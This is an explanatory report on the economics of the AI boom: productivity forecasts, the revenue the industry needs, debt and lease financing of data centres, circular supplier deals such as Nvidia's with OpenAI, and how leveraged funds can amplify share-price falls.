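For now, AI is probably also raising some British prices. Demand for memory chips and related products has pushed up export prices in China and other Asian economies, and the Bank thinks this has contributed to the recent rise in British goods prices. Higher productivity would let the economy grow faster without causing inflation. The AI boom has already increased demand in Britain, but most of the extra capacity has yet to arrive.

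### How much the industry has to earn

Higher productivity among customers does not guarantee the profits that investors in AI companies need. Gartner, a technology research company, expects AI investment as a whole to fall short of a worthwhile return until at least 2032, ServerNews reports. Gartner defines a worthwhile return as 12 per cent on invested capital, which is a year's operating profit after tax divided by the money invested. On $1 trillion of investment, that would be $120 billion a year. If Gartner is right, an investor who had counted on that return by 2029 will wait at least three more years.

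Bain & Company, a management consultancy, estimates that by 2031 the AI industry must take in $6 trillion a year to recover the cost of its infrastructure. That is about 5 per cent of what the world now produces in a year. This figure depends heavily on how much companies build, because they will need less revenue if they build less. In 2025 Bain estimated that the industry would need revenue of $2 trillion a year by 2030 to support about $500 billion of annual investment, or four dollars of revenue for every dollar invested. If Bain has kept that ratio, $6 trillion would support $1.5 trillion of investment a year.

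If productivity worldwide rose for five years by the extra 0.9 per cent a year that UK managers in the British survey expect, world output would end up about 4.6 per cent higher than otherwise. Output is now about $120 trillion, so the gain would be about $5.5 trillion a year. The AI industry would have to collect $6 trillion, slightly more than the entire gain, which would leave its customers worse off.

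That comparison is too harsh in one respect, because companies can pay for AI not only from additional output but also from money they now spend on other software, advertising or wages. But customers will want to keep much of any saving, and competition from cheap open-weight models will help them do so. To earn $6 trillion by 2031, the industry would probably need productivity gains well above those that British managers expect, or a very large share of existing budgets.

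Gartner and Bain both have a commercial interest in these forecasts. Gartner advises companies that buy technology, and a warning that some AI suppliers may not survive gives those companies a reason to pay for its assessments. Bain advises companies on adopting AI and investors on what to buy, so it can win clients whether they are optimistic or worried about AI. This doesn't make the estimates wrong, but the industry's prices and products change within months. The forecasts are more useful for judging how much has to go right for AI to pay off than for predicting when it will.

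### Could the wait be shorter this time?

The delay in Bailey's examples fell from eight decades for steam to four for electricity. Intel sold its first microprocessor in 1971, and the surge in American productivity that economists credit to computers began about 25 years later. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but there are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. A factory owner had to buy motors and put up a new building to use electricity, whereas a company can start using a new AI model over the internet on the day of its release and pay only for what it uses.

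AI might also do some of the complementary work itself. Bailey gave the example of Henry Bessemer, who invented a way to make cheap steel and then, to turn it into a business, had to think through the constraints, draw up a plan, check each step and carry it out. Bailey thought that AI systems that learn by trial and error could get much further through these steps, with less time, cost and human help. If an AI system can redesign a company's billing, test the new process and write the instructions for staff, it shortens the kind of reorganisation that delayed the gains from electricity.

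Bailey accepts part of this argument. He said that the cycle from invention to innovation might have shortened drastically, and noted that a new AI model now lasts only three or four months before being replaced. But he still thought AI might take somewhat longer to contribute substantially to growth. Companies that use AI reorganise every few years, even though the models can improve every few months.

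The economist Carl Benedikt Frey is more pessimistic. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided, and that the gains will disappoint even though the technology is powerful. To illustrate, suppose a team needs 100 hours to release a piece of software, 30 to write the code and 70 to decide what to build, test it and get approval. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, each release takes 80 hours and the team can produce 25 per cent more software. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could produce only 43 per cent more.

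Checking can use up some of the time that AI saves. Heaton cites a finding that UK workers reported spending 6.4 hours a week fixing AI output. But a more reliable model needs less checking, and a more capable one can take over some of the testing and planning in the other 70 hours. The argument for a short wait therefore depends on AI improving across the whole job, because further progress on the part it already does well will add less and less.

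American productivity figures are not yet conclusive. Frey notes that US output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before the surge faded. In the last quarter of 2025 it grew at an annualised rate of 1.8 per cent. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, grew by just 0.2 per cent over the year. *Is UK productivity growth low?* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, is more hopeful and credits technology with speeding up American productivity growth in recent years. But "technology" covers much more than AI, and part of the improvement dates from soon after Covid, before most companies were using much AI. Frey's figures also end before the models of 2026 came into use.

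If AI pays off quickly in Britain, productivity should keep growing by 1.5 per cent a year or more after companies have finished shedding surplus staff. The industries that use AI most should move clearly ahead of the rest and grow faster than they did before Covid. The gains managers say AI has already brought should rise towards the 0.9 points a year they now predict. Total output would also have to grow faster, because cutting low-paid jobs can raise productivity on its own. The ONS plans to publish figures for separate industries under its new method in February 2027, which will make some of these comparisons more reliable.

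All of this could happen while competition passed the benefits to AI's users, so investors will need different evidence. They should look at whether customers renew and enlarge their contracts at prices that cover the full cost of the computing, including replacing old chips. Until enough customers do, the data centres will need other funding.

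## Borrowing to build data centres

Hyperscalers used to pay for most of their data centres with cash from advertising, online shopping and software. But in 2025, according to the Bank of England, AI companies needed more investment than their cash flow could fund. For example, a company that has $150 billion a year left after running costs can easily invest $60 billion. If it triples its investment to $180 billion, it has to find $30 billion elsewhere, even though its business is as healthy as before.

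By early May 2026, the investment bank Morgan Stanley expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest roughly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to FXStreet's *The AI boom is starting to look like a credit bubble* (2026). Analysts' forecasts for these companies' investment in 2028 rose from less than $600 billion in December 2025 to over $1 trillion by the following summer.

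A company that is short of cash can sell new shares, and Alphabet raised just under $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026. Selling shares is safer for the financial system than borrowing, because shareholders have no right to repayment. But it means existing shareholders give up part of all future profits, whereas a lender accepts a fixed return. Morgan Stanley estimates that debt could supply more than half of the outside money data centres need between 2026 and 2028.

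### Bonds backed by the whole company

AI companies borrow most heavily by selling investment-grade US dollar bonds, mainly to insurers, pension funds and bond funds. No particular building or chip secures these bonds, and the company has to repay them from whatever it earns. If one data centre stands empty, shareholders bear the loss through lower profits. Bondholders go unpaid only if the company runs out of money, although their bonds can lose value earlier if investors start to doubt that it can repay. Early in 2026 Alphabet borrowed £1 billion for 100 years, many times longer than its chips will be useful.

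At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers accounted for 3 per cent of outstanding dollar investment-grade debt. But they sold over 15 per cent of the new bonds issued between January and early May 2026, the Bank of England reported. JP Morgan expected technology to overtake banking as the largest sector in this market by the end of the year. An insurer that buys some of every bond therefore lends more and more to AI companies without choosing to. In July the Bank found that investors were readily buying the new bonds and asking for little extra yield.

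Weaker companies sell high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because rating agencies consider the borrower more likely to default. By the time of the July report, AI companies had issued 41 per cent of the year's new US high-yield bonds, excluding those that only replaced old debt. Many of these borrowers have no large advertising or software business to fall back on. One is CoreWeave, which runs data centres and rents out computing power. Its unsecured bonds due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. A yield that high means investors see a serious risk of default.

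### Leases, special-purpose companies and guarantees

A hyperscaler can also rent a data centre and leave the borrowing to its landlord. Banks or bond investors lend to the landlord, with the building and future rent as security. If the hyperscaler leaves when the lease ends, the landlord loses the rent. The lenders also lose money if the landlord can neither find another tenant nor sell the building for enough to repay them.

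A long lease is much like a debt for the tenant, but it may not appear on the tenant's balance sheet for years. Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease liability only when it gets the use of the building. If it signs a lease in 2026 for a data centre that opens in 2028, the lease is an off-balance-sheet commitment until then, and investors have to look for it in the notes to the accounts.

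The landlord is often a special-purpose company that investors set up to own a single project. They put in some of the money, and the company borrows the rest from banks, bond buyers or private credit funds. These lenders have a claim on the project's buildings, equipment and contracts, but usually not on the hyperscaler that rents the data centre. If the project fails, its owners lose their stake first and the lenders bear any further loss. The hyperscaler loses only what it has invested or promised to pay. Some of these companies also sell securities backed by bundles of loans or leases, which spreads the risk among many more investors.

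Meta used such an arrangement for a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80 per cent of the project and Meta kept 20 per cent. Meta's leases initially run for only four years, while the bonds that pay for the campus run until 2049, so bond buyers needed protection in case Meta left early. Meta promised that if it left during the first 16 years and the campus had lost too much value, it would cover part of the shortfall, up to a limit.

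Meta's promise is a guarantee, an agreement to bear someone else's loss without lending any money. If a special-purpose company owes $8 billion and its assets sell for $5 billion, a full guarantee costs the guarantor $3 billion and the lenders lose nothing. If the guarantee is limited to $1 billion, the lenders lose $2 billion. They could lose all $3 billion if the guarantor also failed, which is a particular danger when the guarantor depends on AI too, as a chip supplier does. The Bank of England therefore judges the risk of this debt largely by the quality of the leases and guarantees behind it.

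### Private credit and loans secured on chips

Private credit funds lend to data-centre developers and special-purpose companies, usually with a claim on the building, the equipment or the customers' payments. The funds get their money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy individuals, and often borrow from banks. If a loan goes bad, the fund's investors lose money first, and the banks lose money only if the losses are large. The OECD estimates that the share of private credit going into AI investment rose from 9 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025.

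Faisal reports that some private credit funds now choose more carefully among AI and data-centre deals because they worry about borrowers' ability to repay. The American banks Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly offered portfolios of AI loans to other investors, and the Spanish bank BBVA is considering a deal to pass on the risk of about €500 million of data-centre loans. The banks may just be following their usual practice of limiting how much they lend to any one industry. But such deals can also mean that other investors, rather than the bank that made the loan, lose money if the borrower defaults.

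Other lenders take the chips as security. In August 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar Capital and Blackstone. If a borrower stops paying, the lenders can seize the chips and sell them or rent them out. They bear the loss if the chips bring in less than the borrower owes, unless someone has guaranteed the loan.

Until mid-2026 most AI debt paid for buildings rather than the chips inside them, but borrowing for chips is likely to grow. JP Morgan estimates that AI chips may need more than $2 trillion of funding over five years. Faisal reports that in November SpaceX, which makes rockets and develops AI, agreed a $32 billion debt deal to pay for access to chips.

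### The debt on one data centre

Suppose a special-purpose company builds a data centre for $10 billion. Its owners put in $2 billion, and it borrows $8 billion at 7 per cent interest, to repay in equal yearly instalments over five years. For a loan L at interest rate i over n years, the instalment is

L × i/(1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ)

An $8 billion loan at 7% interest, repaid in five equal annual payments, requires $8 billion × 0.07/(1 − 1.07⁻⁵), or $1.95 billion a year. In the first year, $560 million of that is interest and the rest reduces the loan.

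If the data centre has an operating income (revenue minus electricity, staff and other running costs) of $2.5 billion a year, it can pay the instalment and have about $550 million left. That is an excellent return for owners who put in $2 billion. But if operating income is 25 per cent lower, at $1.875 billion, it falls about $76 million short of the instalment. Operating income can drop by about 22 per cent before the company has to find money elsewhere.

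The data centre could stay open despite a gap of $76 million. The owners might add money to protect their stake, or the lenders might agree to wait for payment, because a working data centre is worth more to them than an empty one. If operating income halved, the gap would be $700 million a year, and the owners would have much less reason to keep paying.

Spreading the loan over ten years would cut the instalment to $1.14 billion, and the company could then lose more than half of its operating income and still pay. But it would still owe $4.7 billion after five years, when its chips might be worth very little. At an interest rate of 18 per cent, which CoreWeave's bonds recently yielded, the instalment on the five-year loan would be $2.56 billion, more than the data centre earns even in a good year.

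### How quickly chips lose value

An AI chip can stop earning enough to repay the loan that bought it long before it stops working. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run, $1.50 is left for the loan. If newer chips then do the same work more cheaply and the old chip's rent falls to 70 cents, the owner will keep running it because it still makes 20 cents an hour, but that will not cover repayments based on $1.50. A chip may therefore stay in use for eight years but earn enough to service its debt for only three or four of them.

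The speed of this decline matters to anyone who lends against chips. A borrower who takes out an $800 million loan on chips that cost $1 billion, also at 7 per cent over five years, still owes $512 million after two years. If the chips lose 20 per cent of their value each year, they are worth $640 million by then, and the lender can recover the full debt by selling them. If they lose 40 per cent a year, they are worth $360 million, and selling them would leave the lender about $150 million short.

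The real loss could be larger, because borrowers are most likely to default when demand for computing is weak. Used chips also sell for the least at such times, especially if several lenders are selling at once. Resale prices from years when chips were scarce are therefore a poor guide to what a lender would recover in a slump.

The Bank of England found mixed evidence on how long chips will remain useful. Shortages and continuing demand for older models suggest that chips will earn money for longer, but rapid innovation and efficiency gains could make them obsolete sooner. The hyperscalers also disagree. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate of the useful life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers to five and a half years.

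These estimates also affect reported profits, because companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. Chips that cost $6 billion reduce profit by $1 billion a year over six years, or by $2 billion a year over three, though the company pays the same amount of cash either way. If it assumes six years and the chips are useful for only three, it overstates its profit in the early years, and its shares look cheaper relative to earnings than they are.

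Lenders who finance only the building still face some of this risk. Data-centre debt has tended to run for more than ten years, and newer chips may need more power and cooling than an older building can provide. If so, the building would bring in less rent and sell for less, but the borrower would still owe the same amount.

### What the Bank's three totals measure

The Bank has published three large figures for AI borrowing in 2026. They differ in whose obligations they count, which kinds and over what period.

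| Figure | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | New AI-related debt worldwide | January to early September 2026 |
| Over $305 billion | New bonds from hyperscalers | All of 2026, including a forecast for the last weeks |
| Just over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' existing debt and their other commitments | Total as estimated in November 2026 |

Dina reports that the $450 billion was already more than double the total for all of 2025. At least about $145 billion of this debt must have been raised by borrowers other than hyperscalers or in forms other than bonds, because hyperscalers cannot have sold more bonds by early September than they will sell in the full year. Chipmakers and data-centre operators also sell bonds. Together with the hyperscalers, they are borrowing more through bonds than the UK government, according to Morningstar.

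The $305 billion is about 8 per cent of the investment-grade bonds that companies worldwide are expected to issue in 2026, which implies a total of about $3.8 trillion. The 15 per cent in the July report was higher because it covered only dollar bonds issued in the first months of the year. The forecast for hyperscalers has risen since July, when the Bank cited a Barclays projection of $240 billion for 2026. That was already well above the $150 billion to $170 billion of comparable debt that the six largest US banks typically issue in a year. Part of the increase in the forecast may be because the Bank counted five hyperscalers in July and had added SpaceX by November.

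The $4 trillion includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). It is useful as a measure of how much the companies have promised to pay whether or not AI earns what they expect, but it is not a forecast of losses. A hyperscaler that honours a purchase commitment gets chips or electricity in return, and a guarantor pays nothing if the borrower repays the loan.

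Adding the $450 billion to the $4 trillion would count some obligations twice. Both figures include the hyperscalers' new bonds. The smaller figure may also include a special-purpose company's loan, while the larger one includes the hyperscaler's lease, whose payments are used to repay that loan.

The OECD found that nine hyperscalers, a wider group than the Bank's, planned to invest $4.1 trillion between 2026 and 2030, according to a summary by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York. This figure is similar to the Bank's total but measures planned spending, some of which will go on meeting commitments the Bank counted. The OECD's figure already looks low. On Morgan Stanley's estimates, five companies alone will invest $1.9 trillion in 2026 and 2027. That would leave $2.2 trillion for all nine over the following three years, about $730 billion a year, which is less than the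 five are spending now.

The OECD also calculated that if the nine companies financed half of their $4.1 trillion of spending with bonds, their annual issuance would equal 15 per cent of the past yearly average for all non-financial companies worldwide. They would need to raise $410 billion a year. In 2025 they raised $122 billion from bonds, less than a third of that amount.

### Strong borrowers and hidden risks

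Most of this debt could prove safe. The largest borrowers have high credit ratings and profitable businesses outside AI, and they can hold off on new projects if demand disappoints. The company that invested $180 billion a year could go back to $60 billion and would again have $90 billion a year to repay its debts. But the more of its investment it has already committed to leases and purchase contracts, the longer it would take to cut back.

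Long contracts can protect lenders too. A hyperscaler might agree to pay enough rent to give the $10 billion data centre its $2.5 billion a year for five years, whether or not it uses the computing power. If demand then falls by 25 per cent, the hyperscaler bears the loss and the lenders still get their $1.95 billion. This works as long as the tenant can pay and the contract doesn't end before the loan does. Investors seem to distinguish between strong and weak borrowers. According to EconoTimes, the Bank reported in November that lower-rated companies linked to AI had to pay a wider margin over safe interest rates, in a year when hyperscalers raised record sums.

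Data centres are also real assets, and their grid connections are valuable where new ones take years to get. But the first lenders can lose money even on a useful asset. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fibre-optic cables that later carried much of the internet's traffic. Two of them, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002, and their creditors lost billions of dollars.

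The Bank of England accepts that the hyperscalers are strong but worries that outsiders cannot easily tell which debts that strength protects. In November it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Commitments outside the balance sheet make it harder to judge whether a company could meet all its future payments, and investors may not know how much they have at stake. A pension fund might own a hyperscaler's bonds, a stake in a private credit fund and a security backed by data-centre rents. All three may depend on the same hyperscaler, even though they look like separate investments.

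The Bank of England estimated the hyperscalers' commitments at $4 trillion, but it is harder to find out who has lent against them, which lenders would be repaid first and how much each guarantee covers. These gaps do not prove that the lending is bad. In December 2025, after the two defaults in the American car trade, the Bank observed that a wide range of investors can help to absorb losses. That is less reassuring when investors do not know their own share of the risk, because they may then refuse to lend even to companies that could comfortably repay.

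## Deals in which AI companies finance one another

Some of the money for AI data centres comes from the companies that sell the chips. In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then buys from the supplier. Such deals were causing unease on Wall Street in October 2025, according to Insurance Journal. By November 2026, the Bank of England was also using the word "circular".

### How a chipmaker can fund its own sales

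Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for a stake in an AI developer, and the developer orders $10 billion of chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales. The developer announces a large funding round and far more computing power. Both companies appear to be growing, but the chipmaker's own money paid for the chips, and none of it has come from AI users yet.

If the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, the chipmaker reports a profit of $7.5 billion, even though it has in effect swapped chips for shares and has $2.5 billion less cash than before. If investors expect the same profit every year and pay 25 times profit for the chipmaker's shares, the deal adds almost $190 billion to its market value.

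If the developer's value halves, the chipmaker loses $5 billion on its stake. If the developer then cannot raise money for next year's order, the chipmaker also loses $7.5 billion of profit. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, described Nvidia as "kind of double exposed" in this way (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*).

The true cost of the stake depends on what else the chipmaker could have done with the chips. In a shortage, it could have sold them for $10 billion in cash, so the stake cost it $10 billion. In a glut, the chips might have gone unsold, and the stake cost only the $2.5 billion spent making them. Suppliers are therefore most tempted to fund their customers when ordinary demand is weak, which is also when their sales figures are least reliable.

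### Nvidia's changing deal with OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI's data centres. By February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was saying the figure was "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that Nvidia instead bought a $30 billion stake in OpenAI.

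Reports emerged in July that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for OpenAI. Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5 per cent during the day (Fortune, 2026). On 17 August the company agreed to a smaller guarantee of up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease a data-centre campus in Ohio (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026).

Nvidia (2026) announced that SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The campus will use only Nvidia's computing equipment. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which had received $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank some months earlier. OpenAI therefore owns part of the company it will lease from, and Nvidia will own part of both companies.

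If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia has to cover part of the lease and power payments and part of any loss in the site's value. The guarantee takes effect in stages as buildings open between 2028 and 2030, and it shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent, according to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Huang resigned on 12 November, has put Nvidia's total credit guarantees at $118 billion. The Ohio campus accounts for $105 billion of that, although Nvidia should not have to pay any of it before 2028.

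Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue each time OpenAI fills the first part of the campus with a new generation of chips, so the guarantee is attractive as long as OpenAI can pay. In the worst case, Nvidia would lose the $30 billion it invested in OpenAI, up to $105 billion on the guarantee, and the future orders.

Nvidia denies that this is circular financing, saying "OpenAI will pay the lease." But OpenAI loses money, so it pays its bills partly with money from investors, including Nvidia. The denial will be convincing once OpenAI earns enough from its customers to cover the lease.

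### AMD, CoreWeave and Oracle

AMD, a rival chipmaker, offered its own shares to OpenAI instead of cash. Under a deal announced in October 2025, OpenAI plans to install enough AMD chips to use six gigawatts of power. In return, AMD gave it a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages, as it installs chips and as AMD's share price rises.

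The last stage of the warrant requires AMD's share price to reach $600. At that price the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI could sell them to pay for chips. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company. The warrant works like a discount that grows with AMD's share price. That price jumped by almost a quarter on the day of the announcement. OpenAI planned to install the first gigawatt of chips in the second half of 2026, when it would earn the first shares.

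*Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026) reports that Nvidia has built up a 10 per cent stake in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out. In September 2025 Nvidia also agreed to buy, until April 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion. This gives CoreWeave's lenders some protection against weak demand, but Nvidia could end up paying to use chips it had already sold.

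The money can also pass through a third company. By October 2025 OpenAI had a $300 billion deal with Oracle, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on ‘high risk’ AI bubble*. Oracle is borrowing to build data centres, which it fills largely with Nvidia's chips. Money that Nvidia invests in OpenAI can therefore return to Nvidia through Oracle, whose accounts show only an ordinary sale to OpenAI and an ordinary purchase from Nvidia. OpenAI's payments were due to start in 2027 and run for about five years, so in late 2026 it has yet to pay most of the $300 billion.

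### One forecast behind several companies

Links like these help explain why the Bank of England worries that trouble in one market will spread to another. Suppose a developer expects its customers to pay $20 billion a year by 2030, and so agrees to rent computing power for $12 billion a year. The cloud company borrows $30 billion against this contract and orders chips. The chipmaker adds the order to its sales forecast, and its shares rise.

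The developer's investors, the cloud company's lenders and the chipmaker's shareholders all depend on the developer's guess about 2030, even though their bets seem separate. If the developer's customers pay only $10 billion a year, it cannot cover its rent from revenue, the cloud company struggles to repay its loan and the chipmaker loses its next order. Morningstar reported that the Bank had warned these commitments could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell.

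Company accounts can hide this dependence. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer has to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered, so the contract looks like safe income to the seller. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, the US Federal Reserve counted more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees of assets' future value at seven technology companies. Some of the seven buy from one another, as Oracle and Microsoft do from Nvidia, so a promise that makes one company riskier can make another look safer.

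An insurer that avoids OpenAI's shares as too risky might still own bonds issued by Oracle and CoreWeave, shares in Nvidia and part of a fund that lends to SB Energy. To estimate its losses if OpenAI failed, the insurer would need to know how much of each company's income comes from OpenAI, and who has guaranteed OpenAI's payments and on what conditions. Companies often keep such terms confidential, and private companies publish much less than listed ones.

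Regulators also have trouble tracing these risks. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose companies, private credit funds and utilities, but that total does not show how much of the lending relies on the same few AI contracts. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that "it is hard to know where risk resides".

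Circular deals also make "intrinsic demand hard to gauge", as the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned in November. When chip sales double, the sales figures don't show whether businesses are using far more AI or whether chipmakers and other investors have given AI companies far more money to spend.

### Lucent's loans to Winstar

Equipment makers such as Lucent, Nortel and Cisco also funded their customers during the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, a practice called vendor financing. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company building a wireless network for businesses. Winstar used much of the money to buy equipment and services from Lucent, which reported the purchases as sales.

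In April 2001 Lucent, by then short of cash itself, refused to lend Winstar any more, and Winstar went bankrupt owing it hundreds of millions of dollars. Other Lucent customers were failing too. A US appeals court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report higher revenue.

Nvidia is in a much stronger position. Kisner said its free cash flow could cover its investments. Its chips are also scarce and in heavy use, whereas most of the fibre-optic cable laid during the telecoms boom carried no traffic when the boom ended. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the Federal Reserve had found that data-centre investment might soon outpace the telecoms boom, but that the hyperscalers' cash flow had reduced their need to borrow, at least until 2026.

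Nvidia also funds its customers differently from Lucent, which mostly made loans that customers such as Winstar had to repay on time. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is an equity stake, which OpenAI does not have to repay and so cannot default on.

A guarantee is closer to Lucent's loans, because the supplier loses money if the customer cannot pay. Yicai, citing the Federal Reserve, reports that chip designers often guarantee the resale value of chips that their customers use as security for loans. In a slump, the designer would have to cover any shortfall just as its sales of new chips fell.

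### When supplier finance makes sense

Supplier finance is common and often sensible. Carmakers have lent money to car buyers for about a century, and a buyer who needs a loan can still have a real use for the car. Nvidia argues that AI developers can have plenty of customers and still lack the long financial record that lenders want. Sites with enough land and power are scarce, so Nvidia secures them in advance, as it does with parts for its chips. Kress also wants to help Nvidia's own suppliers pay for faster expansion.

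Nvidia's sales are too large for its investments to explain most of them directly. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. Its revenue in the last six of those months was $212 billion, so even if every dollar it invested had come back as an order, most of its revenue would have come from elsewhere. Estrada (2026) called Nvidia's August results, with revenue up 106 per cent in a year, the toughest rebuttal yet to those who see a bubble.

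But that comparison understates Nvidia's influence. A stake or guarantee from Nvidia makes it easier for a customer to borrow, so one dollar from Nvidia can support several dollars of orders. Nvidia says it also plans to work with Blackstone, KKR and four other financial firms to raise over $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. This would make the industry less dependent on Nvidia's own money, but the investors' returns would still have to come from people who pay to use AI.

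Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of chips with the supplier's money. The chips last four years and cost $1 billion a year to run. If customers pay $4 billion a year for AI run on them, the developer has $12 billion left after four years of running costs, more than the chips cost. The supplier has only brought forward a purchase that customers would have paid for anyway. If customers pay $2 billion a year, the developer has only $4 billion left and needs new investors to cover the other $6 billion.

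Who bears such a shortfall depends on the contract terms. Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI could shrink to $30 billion because it was only a letter of intent. That protected Nvidia's shareholders, but anyone who had lent money expecting OpenAI to receive the full $100 billion would have risked heavy losses. A binding contract would have given those lenders more protection.

The guarantee is also safer if the asset behind it is useful to someone else. The Ohio deal looks better in this respect than a loan secured on chips, because land and a power supply will outlast several generations of chips. Nvidia says that if OpenAI leaves, it can sell the capacity to another tenant. It probably could do so if OpenAI had lost its customers to a competitor, because the competitor would need more computing. But if businesses were spending less on AI overall, other tenants would be cutting back too,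 and Nvidia would have to pay out on its guarantee while its own sales were falling.

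## How a fall in prices can feed on itself

Losses on leases and guarantees take months or years to appear, but share prices can drop in an afternoon. Most shareholders can then choose whether to sell or wait, though some have to sell because they have borrowed money or promised to repay their own investors. Their sales push prices down further, which can force others to sell too. This can turn an ordinary correction into a disorderly one, even if nothing more has gone wrong at the companies.

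### A fund with five times leverage

Suppose a hedge fund buys $100 of shares with $20 of its own money and $80 of borrowed money. Its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own money, is 5. If share prices fall by 5 per cent, the shares are worth $95. The fund still owes $80, so it has $15 of its own money left, and its leverage has risen to 6.3 without any new borrowing.

Hedge funds usually borrow from a prime broker, the part of a large bank that lends to funds and holds their shares as security. The broker sets a margin, the proportion of the shares' value that the fund must cover with its own money. A fund with $95 of shares and $80 of debt has $15 of its own money in the shares, but at a margin of 20 per cent it needs $19. The broker therefore makes a margin call, a demand for the missing $4, often payable within a day. If the fund has no spare cash, it has to sell shares. Its $15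 is enough to hold only $75 of shares, so it must sell $20 worth and use the money to repay debt.

In general, a fund that returns to its old leverage after a fall has to sell

value of assets × percentage fall × (leverage − 1)

In this example, the sale is $100 × 0.05 × 4, or $20. With leverage of two, the sale would be $5, and a fund with no debt would not have to sell anything.

How far the price falls next depends on how many buyers there are. Suppose the fund represents a group of funds that own the same shares, and their $20 sale pushes the price down another 2 per cent. They lose a further $1.50 and have to sell $6 more. If each dollar of selling has the same effect as before, the next sale is about $1.60, and the sales soon shrink to almost nothing. The total fall is about 7.7 per cent, including the original 5 per cent. But if buyers are scarce and the first sale pushes the price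 down 8 per cent, the funds' own money drops from $15 to $9 and they have to sell another $24, more than the first time.

Brokers can make this worse, because they often protect themselves by asking for a higher margin when prices swing more. If the broker in the example raises it to 25 per cent after the first fall, the fund's $15 supports only $60 of shares, and it has to sell $35 instead of $20. Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen showed in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009) how losses, higher margins and a shortage of buyers can reinforce one another. In December 2025, the Bank of England described a similar "feedback loop of further forced selling" in the gilt market, quoted in City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*.

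A position is crowded when many investors hold it and would want to sell at the same time. Each fund may know that it could sell a block of chip shares in a day without moving the price much, but ten funds each selling that much on the same day could not. Archegos Capital Management, a private investment firm, used money from several banks to build enormous positions in a few companies, and no bank could see how much the others had financed. When Archegos failed to meet its margin calls in March 2021, the banks sold many of the same shares within days. Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion.

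### Investors who sell without owing anything

Some investors follow rules that make them sell after a fall. A trend-following fund buys assets that have been rising and sells those that have been falling, for instance when a price drops below its 200-day average. Other funds aim for a steady level of risk, so they might halve their holdings if daily price swings double. Such rules can limit one fund's losses, but they add to the selling when many funds follow them. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6 per cent. One cause was portfolio insurance, a strategy in which institutions sold more as prices fell.

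Levered exchange-traded funds follow a similar rule every day. An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, is an investment fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange, and a levered one promises a multiple of the day's return. If investors have $100 in an ETF that doubles the return, it needs $200 of exposure to the market. If the market falls 5 per cent, the fund loses $10, leaving $90 of investors' money and $190 of exposure. It now needs only $180 of exposure, so it sells $10 before the next day. After a 5 per cent rise, it would buy $10.

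These funds are small compared with the market. In July, the Bank of England estimated that levered equity ETFs in the United States held about $200 billion, against $15 trillion in ordinary ones. If all $200 billion were investors' money in ETFs that double the daily return, a 5 per cent fall would make the funds sell about $20 billion of exposure. That might do little harm if the sales were spread over the whole US market, but recent growth has been greatest in funds that hold AI shares, so much of the selling would hit the same companies.

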